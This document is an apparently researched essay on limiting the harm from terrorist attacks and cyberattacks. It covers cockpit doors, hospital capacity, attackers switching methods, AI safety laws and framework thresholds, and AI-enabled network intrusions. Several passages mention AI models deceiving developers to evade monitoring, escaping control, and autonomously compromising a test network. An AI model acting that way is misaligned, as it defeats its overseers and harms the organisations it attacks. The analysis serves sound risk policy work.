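A reinforced cockpit door limits harm by keeping hijackers away from the controls. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed roughly 2,750 people, fewer than 150 of whom were passengers and crew on the two planes. Hijackers who can't get into the cockpit may still kill people on board, but they can't fly the plane into a skyscraper. The United States gave airlines until April 2003 to fit doors that resist bullets and forced entry.

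No terrorists have flown an airliner into a building since September 11, 2001, but this is weak evidence that reinforced cockpit doors work. Such attacks were extremely rare before 2001 too, and airport screening and crew training changed at the same time as the doors. Passengers also stopped expecting to survive a hijacking by cooperating, and those on the fourth plane hijacked on September 11 fought back before airlines had installed any of the new doors. The main reason to credit the doors is that they make it harder for hijackers to reach the controls.

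A locked cockpit door limits what outsiders can do, but it also makes an insider harder to stop. In March 2015 the door worked as designed when a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

### Emergency care and its capacity

Medical care limits deaths after the attack itself is over. The two bombs at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013 killed three people and injured 264, 20 of them critically, but everyone who reached a hospital survived, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Years of preparation helped Boston respond to Marathon tragedy*. Ambulances took 81 victims to three hospitals within 22 minutes, according to HealthLeaders.

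Boston's hospitals had practiced for years for an attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The official review, summarized in HMP Global Learning Network's *The Boston Bombing Review*, credits the medical response with keeping the toll down. Luck also helped. Doctors told KNPR (2013) that a staffed medical tent stood yards from the explosions, that six top-level trauma centers were within a mile or two, and that a shift change had doubled the number of staff. A single attack can't show how much preparation and luck each contributed.

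In Paris on 13 November 2015 the attackers set off three explosions, shot people at four scenes and held several hundred hostages for three hours. *Paris terrorist attack* (2016) gives a toll of at least 130 dead and more than 250 injured. Fewer than 2% of the patients who reached hospital died there, so nearly all the deaths came earlier. Even excellent hospitals can't save people who die at once or bleed to death during a siege. Tourniquets, which Boston's police have carried since the bombing there, can keep some people alive until they reach a surgeon.

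Response capacity, the amount of harm that the people and equipment on hand can deal with at one time, works as a threshold. Suppose that hospitals can treat K severely wounded people in time, that a share a of those patients die anyway, and that a larger share b of untreated people die. With N severely wounded,

deaths = a·N, if N is at most K

deaths = a·K + b·(N − K), if N is above K

For example, suppose hospitals can treat K = 80 severely wounded people, and that a = 2% of treated people and b = 50% of untreated people die. These values are made up, but the pattern holds whenever untreated people die much more often. An attack with 80 severely wounded people would lead to an average of 1.6 deaths in hospital, and one with 160 would lead to 41.6, so doubling the number of wounded raises deaths 26-fold.

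Several attacks at once can cross the threshold even if hospitals could handle each one alone. In the same example, two attacks that each severely wounded 60 people would cause 2 or 3 deaths in total if they happened on different days, but about 22 if they happened in the same hour and the victims went to the same hospitals. Attacks in distant cities wouldn't add up this way, because each city would have its own hospitals. *Preparation of hospitals for mass casualty incidents in Bavaria, Germany* warns planners that terrorist attacks can last for hours, hit several places and damage infrastructure.

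An attack can also reduce hospital capacity just when victims need it. The explosion of stored ammonium nitrate in the port of Beirut in 2020 was an accident, but it shows what a very large bomb could do. *Beirut Ammonium Nitrate Blast* describes a damaged hospital with injured staff that received nearly 360 victims in an emergency department with a capacity of 42. It could treat and release 270 of them, but the same number of victims would have been far harder to handle if a higher share had had severe wounds.

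Hospitals' spare capacity also depends on timing. *Report on the El Paso Mass Casualty Incident Hospital Response* notes that most operating rooms were empty because the attack came on a Saturday, and that the Boston bombing fell on a holiday with fewer planned operations. Hospitals would have less room after an attack on a busy weekday. Emergency care lowers the death toll of most attacks but can fail in the largest ones, so extreme death tolls remain possible.

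### Do attackers switch to deadlier methods?

Capping the harm from one method of attack may lead attackers to choose another. The best-studied case of this involves metal detectors, which US airports introduced in 1973. Metal detectors prevent attacks instead of capping their harm, but the way terrorists responded is relevant to both approaches.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) uses quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. In its model, the number of attacks of each type depends on earlier numbers of every type, and a new policy can change any of them. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings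 one for one.

Later work supports the fall in hijackings more clearly than the claim that other attacks fully replaced them. *Testing a rational choice model* found that new hijacking attempts became less likely after metal detectors and police checkpoints made capture more certain. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that summarizes research, describes a review in which airport security was associated with about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period studied. When the review combined hijackings and other attacks, the net effect was not statistically significant. According to a Public Safety Canada summary, there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

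None of these results shows whether the new attacks were deadlier. Most assassins aim at one person, while an airliner can carry hundreds, so a shift from attacking airliners to assassinations could have put fewer lives at risk even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Going by the largest attacks in Clauset and colleagues' data, a gun law would lower the worst case if it pushed attackers toward knives, but could raise it if it pushed them toward fire or bombs.

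A cap's benefit can disappear if even a small share of attackers switch to a method it doesn't limit. In the terrorism-like case, a cap at 100 deaths reduces the average death toll from 35 to 25. If one attacker in 15 switches to an uncapped method that kills 175 people, five times the original average, the average goes back to 35. If the new method were even deadlier, fewer attackers would need to switch to cancel the benefit.

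There is little sign that gun laws have led killers to switch to other methods. Chapman and colleagues found no evidence that Australians turned to other lethal methods for homicide or suicide after 1996. In Canada, mass killings with guns became more common relative to other methods after the gun laws of the 1980s, the opposite of what switching would produce. But other methods can also kill many people. An arsonist killed 15 people at a hostel in Childers, Queensland, in 2000, as many as the Bondi gunmen killed, and a man who drove a truck through a crowd in Nice in 2016 killed 86.

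Attackers don't always choose the method that could kill the most people, because it may also be harder to carry out, as the failed bombing of the London Underground on 21 July 2005 shows. This difficulty makes attackers less likely to switch to a deadlier method when the harm from an easy one is capped. The cap becomes less useful if the harder methods become easier.

### Limits that don't depend on spotting the attacker

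These measures limit the rounds in a magazine, keep trucks farther from walls, or get wounded people to a surgeon sooner. They apply equally to attackers whom the police have never heard of. Licensing, however, depends on officials recognizing a dangerous person, and the Bondi gunman with the shotgun was one of about 250,000 people in New South Wales with a standard licence. A lower magazine limit would have restricted him even if no one had suspected him.

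Such a limit still depends on assumptions about the weapon, like how a gun loads or how large a bomb can be. It also requires that the harm stop by itself, as it does with bullets and blasts but not with pathogens or self-spreading malware. Even for guns and bombs, someone has to keep checking that the limit fits what attackers can get. Australia restricted high-capacity lever-action shotguns after an importer announced plans in 2015 to bring in 7,000 of them, but the straight-pull models that followed drew little public attention, and New South Wales did not restrict them until after the Bondi attack.

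## What does it cost to let small attacks through?

A defense that relies on capping harm lets some attacks succeed, and some of those attacks will kill people whom more prevention might have saved. The number of deaths depends partly on which attacks count as small.

### Where "small" ends

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which an advanced AI model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

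The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same numbers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers in both states originally set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis and the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

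Companies differ much more. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quotes California's definition. OpenAI uses a similar threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, and a far higher one in its *Preparedness Framework*, which describes its own approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* give no general numerical threshold.

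| Document | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, xAI | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, for legal compliance | more than 50 killed | $1 billion |
| OpenAI, its own approach | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic | existential threats or destabilized global systems | no figure |
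| Google | "severe" harm, with a lower tier for "significant" harm | no figure |
| Meta | large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | no figure |

With terrorism's tail exponent of 1.4, about one in 10 of the attacks that kill at least 10 people would kill 50 or more, but only one in 1,700 would kill 2,000 or more. Raising the line from 50 deaths to 2,000 would increase the share of this group's deaths caused by attacks below the line from 47% to 88%.

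An attack can also cross the legal line with far fewer than 50 deaths, because serious injuries count too. The Bondi Beach gunmen killed 15 people and wounded 40, which would be enough if at least 36 of the wounded were seriously injured.

None of these documents treats smaller harms as acceptable. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also cover many risks below its threshold, and Meta handles harms that unfold gradually or can be partly remedied under other policies. But both state laws count harm from a single incident, so a thousand separate AI-run thefts of $2 million each might never reach the threshold, despite totaling $2 billion. Meta's framework does list fraud on a massive scale as a catastrophic outcome.

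### Many small attacks, unevenly spread

Small attacks add up. Even without its 20 deadliest attacks, terrorism would have killed about 4,300 people in 2025, 77% of the year's total.

Those deaths are concentrated in a few places. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 1,532 terrorism deaths in Burkina Faso in 2024, a fifth of the world total. The country has about 23 million people, so its death rate from terrorism was roughly 70 times the world average.

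Attackers often target one community within a country, so an attack that only just passes California's line can be a catastrophe for that community. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The country had about 60,000 Muslims, so he killed roughly one in 1,200 of them. The same share of the whole population would have been more than 4,000 people.

The best reply is that money spent on stopping the last few attacks could save more lives elsewhere, and that governments can limit the risk to each person as well as the harm from each attack. They can put guards and barriers at a threatened mosque or synagogue even if the country as a whole tolerates some risk. This reply works only if governments spend the money that way. It also barely applies to Burkina Faso, where attacks succeed because the state can't stop them and there is no excess prevention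 to cut.

### More attacks and more experienced groups

Letting more attacks succeed gives a cap on harm more chances to fail. If security services stopped foiling plots by adults, about three times as many would succeed. The share of successful attacks that exceed the cap would then have to fall by two thirds to keep the risk of a catastrophe the same.

Groups that are left alone can also gain experience. Clauset and Gleditsch found that more experienced groups attack more often but don't kill more people per attack. Based on the median waits between attacks, a group attacks at a rate of about three times a year after its first attack and 17 times a year after its 25th. They compare these groups to growing firms, because attacks bring in recruits, who make more attacks possible.

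If all of a group's attacks are deadly and their severity follows the worldwide pattern, its chance of killing 100 or more people in at least one attack during the year rises from about 0.9% at the slower pace to 5% at the faster one. A reliable cap would remove that danger but not the growing total of smaller attacks. Some of the acceleration may come from selection, because groups that attack rarely, or that the police break up early, never reach a 25th attack.

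An average over hundreds of groups with guns and bombs may also be a poor guide to a group that is trying to master a difficult weapon. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig et al., 2011) describes how the Japanese cult of that name repeatedly failed to kill anyone with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s. The cult then turned to sarin, which its members released in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. The police at first suspected a local resident who had reported the poisoning. Nine months later the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The small attack in Matsumoto had given it practice with a weapon that could have killed many more.

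### Reactions that cost more than the attack

The response to an attack can do far more damage than the attack itself. In *The U.S. Budgetary Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars*, Crawford (2021) estimated the wars' cost to the United States at about $8 trillion, including $2.2 trillion for the future care of veterans. Brown University's Costs of War project, which produced the estimate, also calculated that the fighting had directly killed about 900,000 people, about 300 times the 2,977 killed in the September 11 attacks.

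The attacks don't account for all of this, because the US government chose to invade Iraq, which had no part in them. But ordinary people's reactions also did harm. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks because people drove instead of flying.

Much smaller attacks have also started wars. In Sarajevo in 1914, Gavrilo Princip killed two people, and the war that followed killed about nine million soldiers. On 3 June 1982, gunmen in London badly wounded Israel's ambassador, Shlomo Argov, but killed nobody. Three days later Israel invaded Lebanon to drive out the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), even though the gunmen belonged to a rival group. Lebanese estimates put the deaths that summer at more than 17,000. In both cases the government that attacked already had reasons for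 war, so the shooting determined when the war began, but war might have come without it.

The death toll of an attack is a poor predictor of the response. Gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, and India did not strike Pakistan. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Kashmir in April 2025, India struck Pakistan, and the two nuclear-armed countries fought for four days. By then, India had a different government and different military options. A cap on direct deaths would not have affected either attack.

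Even a tiny chance that an attack starts a war can outweigh the attack's direct harm. Under a cap at 100, an attack is expected to cause 25 deaths. If one attack in 53,000 also set off an average war from the war-like case, with 1.33 million deaths, that expected toll would double. The war figure depends on an assumed limit, but the chance needed is so small that no record of attacks could rule it out.

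A cap may still help by reducing the public pressure for revenge that follows mass deaths. To limit the consequences more reliably, governments need to restrain their response, for example by waiting until investigators have identified the attackers or requiring a parliamentary vote before military action.

### Does counter-terrorism cost more than it saves?

Overreaction can also take the form of spending too much on security at home. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, argued that the United States had done this. They calculated how many attacks would have to be on the way each year for the extra spending since 2001 to pay for itself:

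attacks needed = extra spending / (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

The extra spending was about $75 billion a year. Mueller and Stewart assumed that it removed 45% of the risk, on top of the 50% that earlier measures removed. If each attack would cause $100 million in losses, like the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010, there would have to be 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, for the spending to break even. If each would cause $5 billion in losses, it would take 33 a year. If each would cause $200 billion, roughly the scale of 9/11, it would take one every 14 months.

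They also estimate an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at one in 3.5 million, based on the years 1970 to 2007. Many regulators consider a risk below one in a million too small to justify expensive measures.

The main objection is that averages from past decades don't capture the risk of rare, very large attacks. About nine tenths of the American deaths in that period came from a single day. An average calculated in August 2001 would have been about ten times lower, and another attack of the same size would nearly double the average for the full period. No past attack has used an engineered pathogen, either. If a government valued each life at $10 million, an attack that killed a million people would be a $10 trillion loss. Spending $75 billion a year to remove 45% of that risk would be worthwhile if such an attack would otherwise happen once every 60 years.

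Mueller and Stewart would answer that imagining a disaster doesn't make it likely, and that officials who plan for the worst case often neglect its probability. The risk of the very largest attacks can also justify spending only on measures that would stop or limit them. For example, the risk of a pandemic can't justify the wages of airport guards, who do nothing to stop one.

Their own work on aviation illustrates the difference. Stewart and Mueller (2008), in *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures*, assumed that without new security measures, hijackers would kill 300 people a year on average, equal to one 9/11 every decade. They then compared two of the measures:

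| | Reinforced cockpit doors | Armed air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Assumed share of risk removed | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

The doors, which limit what hijackers can do with a plane, easily passed the test, but the marshals failed it. The shares of risk removed are estimates based on judgment, but the marshals would have to be many times more effective than assumed to do as well as the doors.

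### Learning from small failures

Small attacks and accidents can reveal a weakness before someone exploits it on a larger scale. New York's law makes some use of this by requiring reports of harms much smaller than those it defines as catastrophic. The New York State Legislature's text requires developers to report within 72 hours if anyone dies or is hurt when they lose control of a model, or when someone steals or tampers with one. Even if nobody is hurt, they must also report a model that deceives them outside a test to get around their monitoring, if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. From 2028, a state office will summarize the reports each year for the governor and legislature.

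But the list leaves out a kind of small failure that could warn of a larger one. If someone used an AI model's advice to kill ten people with a chemical weapon, the developer apparently wouldn't have to report it, because the model was neither stolen nor out of control and the harm was below the threshold for catastrophe.

Defenders also learn nothing from a failure they don't recognize. When Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building in 1993, neighbors complained about the smell, but nobody identified the bacteria before the cult moved on to nerve gas. *Molecular Investigation of the Aum Shinrikyo Anthrax Release in Kameido, Japan* (Keim et al., 2001) later reported that a stored sample contained a strain used in animal vaccines, which helps explain why nobody fell ill.

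### Can a government admit that it won't stop every attack?

Governments routinely accept preventable deaths, for example when they set speed limits, and some do so openly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable, and one in 10,000 as the most that a hazardous industry should impose on the public.

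AI companies also publish how much failure they will tolerate, but they measure it by how often their safeguards fail rather than by deaths. xAI will release a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Meta gives an example of its standard in which a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the prompts in a test on biological weapons, and at least 40% when the tester tries to get around the safeguards. These tolerances apply to help with weapons whose harm may be very hard to cap, where a few failures matter most.

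Terrorism is harder to discuss this way because someone intends each death, and voters expect the state to prevent it. When John Kerry said during his 2004 presidential campaign that he wanted to reduce terrorism to a nuisance, President George W. Bush attacked him for it in a television advertisement. Mueller and Stewart think politicians exaggerate the political risk. They point out that voters have often accepted restrained responses. For example, President Reagan withdrew from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 American servicemen in 1983, and he won reelection the next year. But doing little after an attack may be easier to defend than announcing beforehand that some attacks will succeed.

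European human rights law offers a way to state the policy honestly. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities must take reasonable steps against a real and immediate threat to life that they know about or should know about, but that this duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the court found that Russia had failed to take such steps before the 2004 Beslan school siege, in which more than 330 people died. The police had known that militants were planning to attack a school in the area. The court also faulted Russia for failing to investigate the deaths properly.

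A government can therefore decline to pay for perfect prevention and still investigate and punish attacks. It might leave most public places without guards or searches, but follow up specific warnings and pursue everyone involved in even an attack that kills one person. Arrests after a small attack can stop a group before it grows or masters a more dangerous weapon. Japanese investigators found traces of sarin near Aum Shinrikyo's compound in late 1994, but the police did not raid the compound until two days after the subway attack.

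## Can losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks be capped?

Cyberattacks rarely kill anyone directly, so researchers usually measure their severity in money. A company's size limits how much a breach of its systems can cost. The hacks of Marriott and Capital One, two of the largest known, probably used up $350 million and $400 million of insurance, respectively. Events that hit many organizations at once are not limited by the size of any one company, and some have cost billions of dollars.

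### How losses are distributed

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, estimated how often these shared events occur. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for losses with a common cause, and found more than 150 events with at least two victims each. Because deductibles and coverage limits hide the full loss behind a claim, they measured each event by the number of organizations that filed claims, adjusted for how many claims came from each year.

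The sizes fit a power law with a density exponent α of 1.74, so the tail exponent ζ is 0.74. Events ten times as large are 10^0.74, or about 5.5, times rarer. (The paper's formula for this step prints the power as −1.74 instead of −0.74. That would make them 55 times rarer, but the result printed beside it is correct.)

This tail is heavier than terrorism's but slightly lighter than that of wars. As with wars, ζ is below 1, so a cap can remove much of the harm. Suppose losses are proportional to the number of victims, the tail starts at $100 million, and no event can cost more than $200 billion. The average event then costs about $2.5 billion. A cap at $20 billion would halve that average, which is as good as preventing half of all events, and a cap at $2 billion would reduce it by 78%. The starting point and the upper limit are guesses, but a $20 billion cap would still roughly halve the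 average loss if the tail started at $10 million or $1 billion.

Henderson and colleagues also extended the curve far beyond their data. They compared future events with the largest one in the claims, the 2023 theft of data from users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. For each size, the table gives the average number of years between events at least that large, over 10,000 resamples of the data.

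| Size compared with MOVEit | Average wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
| 250 times | 474 years | 1,904 years |

An event 100 times the size of MOVEit would cost $100–250 billion. The researchers consider that manageable for insurers, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $200 billion.

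The figure of 206 years is less reassuring than it looks, because averaging waiting times gives the most weight to the resamples in which large events are rarest. For example, if one resample implies a wait of 20 years and another 400, the average wait is 210 years, but the average yearly chance is 2.6%, or one event every 38 years. The best-fitting exponent alone gives a wait of about 127 years for an event 100 times the size of MOVEit. However, a log-normal and a power law with a cutoff both fit the data slightly better than the pure power law, though not significantly, and both would make huge events rarer.

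The history of cyber losses also fits the forecast poorly. A separate list of cyber catastrophes contains nine events since 1998 that cost at least ten times as much as MOVEit, while the forecast implies about one. Most of the losses on that list date from 1998 to 2004, the years of email worms such as ILOVEYOU and MyDoom, so the rate has changed before and could change again. The insurance claims end in 2024, before AI agents were carrying out many attacks, and they leave out uninsured victims, including many government agencies.

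### One cause, many victims

Correlated losses can produce a heavy tail even if each victim's risk is small, because a shared cause can hit many victims at once. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of a shutdown, about ten shut down in a typical year, and a year with 100 shutdowns is practically impossible. If the shutdowns instead happen only when a supplier they all depend on fails, and that supplier has a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still ten a year, but about 99 years in 100 have no shutdowns and the other has 1,000.

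NotPetya was an attack of this kind. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies used to file taxes. Within hours it spread from offices in Ukraine to the global networks of companies such as the Danish shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update, which grounded flights and delayed operations in hospitals. Henderson and colleagues use an estimate of $1.7 billion for the loss. The insurer Parametrix put it at $5.4 billion for the largest American companies alone, so even for a recent and well-documented event, loss estimates differ by a factor of three.

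### Barriers and backups

Dividing a network into separate parts limits how far an intruder or a worm can get, and reduces the number of new machines that each infected one reaches. Maersk's network lacked such barriers. Maersk had reportedly installed the accounting program on a single computer in its Odessa office, but the malware spread from Ukraine and stopped work at 17 of the company's 76 port terminals.

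Barriers fail if the parts still depend on each other. In 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached the systems that control the pipeline, but the company shut it down for about five days, partly as a precaution. Attackers can also cross a barrier with stolen logins. In 2015 attackers in Ukraine used them to get from power companies' offices into their control systems and cut off electricity.

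Backups limit how long the damage lasts, as long as an attacker can't reach them. Maersk kept about 150 copies of the directory that its whole network relied on, but the copies updated each other over the network, and NotPetya wiped nearly all of them. The only usable copy survived because a power cut had disconnected the office in Ghana that held it. Maersk used that copy to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days.

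Criminals who use ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, look for backups first. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of organizations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to reach their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer, had usable backups after an attack in 2019 and recovered without paying. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars, because restoring thousands of machines took weeks.

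A backup company can be the shared cause of losses at many organizations. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an FBI alert about ARTEX, a tool that uses AI agents to break into networks. In one campaign, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organizations' accounts. The alert doesn't give the number of successful sign-ins. A company that follows the standard advice to keep a copy elsewhere can still lose both copies if an attacker can get into the supplier that stores the backup.

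### Variety, staged updates and patches

Using different software in different places limits how many victims one flaw can affect. The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers but not those running macOS or Linux. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights, while Southwest, which the update didn't affect, flew almost normally.

Suppose the 1,000 companies in the example are divided evenly among ten suppliers, each with its own 1% chance of failing in a given year. The average is still ten shutdowns a year, but a single failure now stops 100 companies instead of 1,000. However, at least one supplier fails in almost one year out of ten, instead of one in a hundred. Using different suppliers therefore caps the harm from each failure but doesn't prevent failures. The cap fails if the ten products contain the same flawed component. Much of the world's software includes the same few open-source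 libraries, so products that look different to a buyer may share a flaw.

Staged updates are a cheaper way to cap losses, and they would have limited the CrowdStrike outage. The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then its customers' computers had already downloaded it. If the file had gone first to 1% of machines, with a pause long enough to notice the crashes, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases.

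Staging works less well against an attacker who plans for it. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to a network-management program. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The code did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, so a trial lasting an hour or a day would have shown nothing wrong.

Staging also conflicts with fast patching, because machines waiting for a security update remain exposed to the flaw it fixes. Patches prevent infections and, once enough machines have them, limit how far a worm can spread. The WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in May 2017, two months after Microsoft fixed the flaw that the worm exploited, so most of those victims could have avoided infection. NotPetya used the same flaw a month later, but it could also collect passwords from an infected machine and use them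 to enter patched ones.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, expects attackers to outpace defenders in the short term, because both will use AI to find the same flaws and attackers can exploit them before a patch is in place. Mozilla got ahead of attackers by using Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, but it had early access to the model. Rescorla would start patching with hospitals, power, water and transport, and with widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it. A shared component helps defenders here, because one repair protects everyone who installs it.

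AI could also translate old programs into languages that rule out whole classes of flaws. Anthropic's Fable model helped move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to a new language in less than two weeks. People can't carefully check that much new code, though, so a rewrite may also add unfamiliar flaws. Many older industrial systems won't get patches or rewrites soon. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in such systems at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

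### Running vital services by hand

If a service can run without its computers, even a complete failure of the network has a limited effect. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies cut off about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and restored everyone's power by hand within about six hours, although the companies' control systems were still damaged months later.

Manual operation requires enough trained people and equipment that still has manual controls. It is slow, and some services are too large to run this way. Change Healthcare, which handled payments and prescriptions for a large share of American hospitals and pharmacies, went down after a ransomware attack in February 2024. Its customers could still treat patients, but they couldn't process millions of claims on paper, and some nearly ran out of money. Each hospital's own measures to cap losses helped little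 because the failure was at a supplier they all shared.

### Measuring resilience by the largest outages

Power companies record enough outages to measure whether their worst events are getting smaller. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) analyzes six years of records from a utility in the northeastern United States. The paper groups power-line outages that overlapped in time into single events and counts an event as large if it had at least 10 outages. The largest of the 558 large events had 1,540 outages.

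Their index multiplies the number of large events per year by the average of ln(N/9.5), where N is the number of outages in an event. The logarithm stops one huge storm from dominating the result. With it, about two years of data give a reasonably precise figure, compared with nearly 12 years without it. The average logarithm is also a good estimate of 1/ζ, so the index combines the frequency of large events with the heaviness of their tail. (Ahmad and Dobson call the tail exponent α.)

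| Main cause | Large events per year | Tail exponent ζ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 46.7 | 1.03 | 45.3 |
| Weather | 4.8 | 0.50 | 9.6 |
| Other | 41.5 | 2.51 | 16.5 |
| All | 93 | 1.3 | 71.5 |

Weather has by far the heaviest tail. When weather is the main cause, events with ten times as many outages are only about three times rarer. For causes other than weather and trees, they are more than 300 times rarer. We would expect this difference if correlated loss drives the tail, because a storm hits many lines at once. However, the estimate for weather rests on only 29 events, and storms also often bring down trees.

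The index is a poor guide to the value of a cap. The researchers roughly estimate that the largest possible event has 5,000 outages. If so, by the cap formula, limiting every event to 100 outages would prevent about 30% of the outages in large events. But it would lower the index by only about 5%, because the index uses a logarithm, which makes it stable but also gives little weight to the very largest events. Halving the number of large events would halve the index. A regulator who rewarded utilities for a lower index would therefore mostly be rewarding them for having fewer events.

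The same approach could track cyber incidents if companies reported all of them consistently. A planner would then have to look at the largest events separately.

### More attacks, or larger ones?

AI-enabled attacks became much more common in late 2026. On 3 November, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

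The agency's account of those attacks suggests that AI had increased their number more than it had changed how they worked. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency found attackers exploiting the same kinds of weakness as before, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future ones may be built for stealth.

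On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI named no victims, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools. Neither agency gave losses, so their statements are evidence of more attacks but not of larger ones.

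An attack becomes large in its later stages, when the intruder moves from machine to machine. Until early 2026, attackers rarely used AI for this step. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Of these attackers, 69% used Anthropic's models to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used the models to move through a network. The researchers rated 33% of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second, partly because more attackers wanted help inside networks they had already entered. Better detection could explain some of the rise, and the ratings measure how worrying the activity was, not how much damage it did.

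Newer models can handle the later stages without help. In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

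The test had no security team watching, whereas a real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. A setup error also gave the models a head start, and AISI had switched off their safeguards. Safeguards only help temporarily, since models that anyone can download and modify tend to match the capabilities of safeguarded models within months. The result is good evidence that barriers inside one network will stop attackers less often, but it doesn't show that AI can cause an event with thousands of victims.

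Even if AI only increased the number of attacks, ten times as many events with a shared cause would make the largest one about 22 times as large, and the event that Henderson and colleagues expect every 206 years would happen about every 21 years. These estimates don't apply to attacks on single companies. Ten times as many of those would cost a great deal but wouldn't necessarily produce another NotPetya.

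AI could also make the tail heavier. Using a variety of products limits losses because an attacker has to find a separate flaw in each one, but that protection shrinks as flaws become easier to find. An attacker with AI agents can also hit many unrelated companies at the same time, even if they share no supplier. In an alert in JC Post, the FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. The companies that help victims recover have limited staff. As with hospitals after a bombing, recovery could become much slower once there are more victims than those staff can handle.

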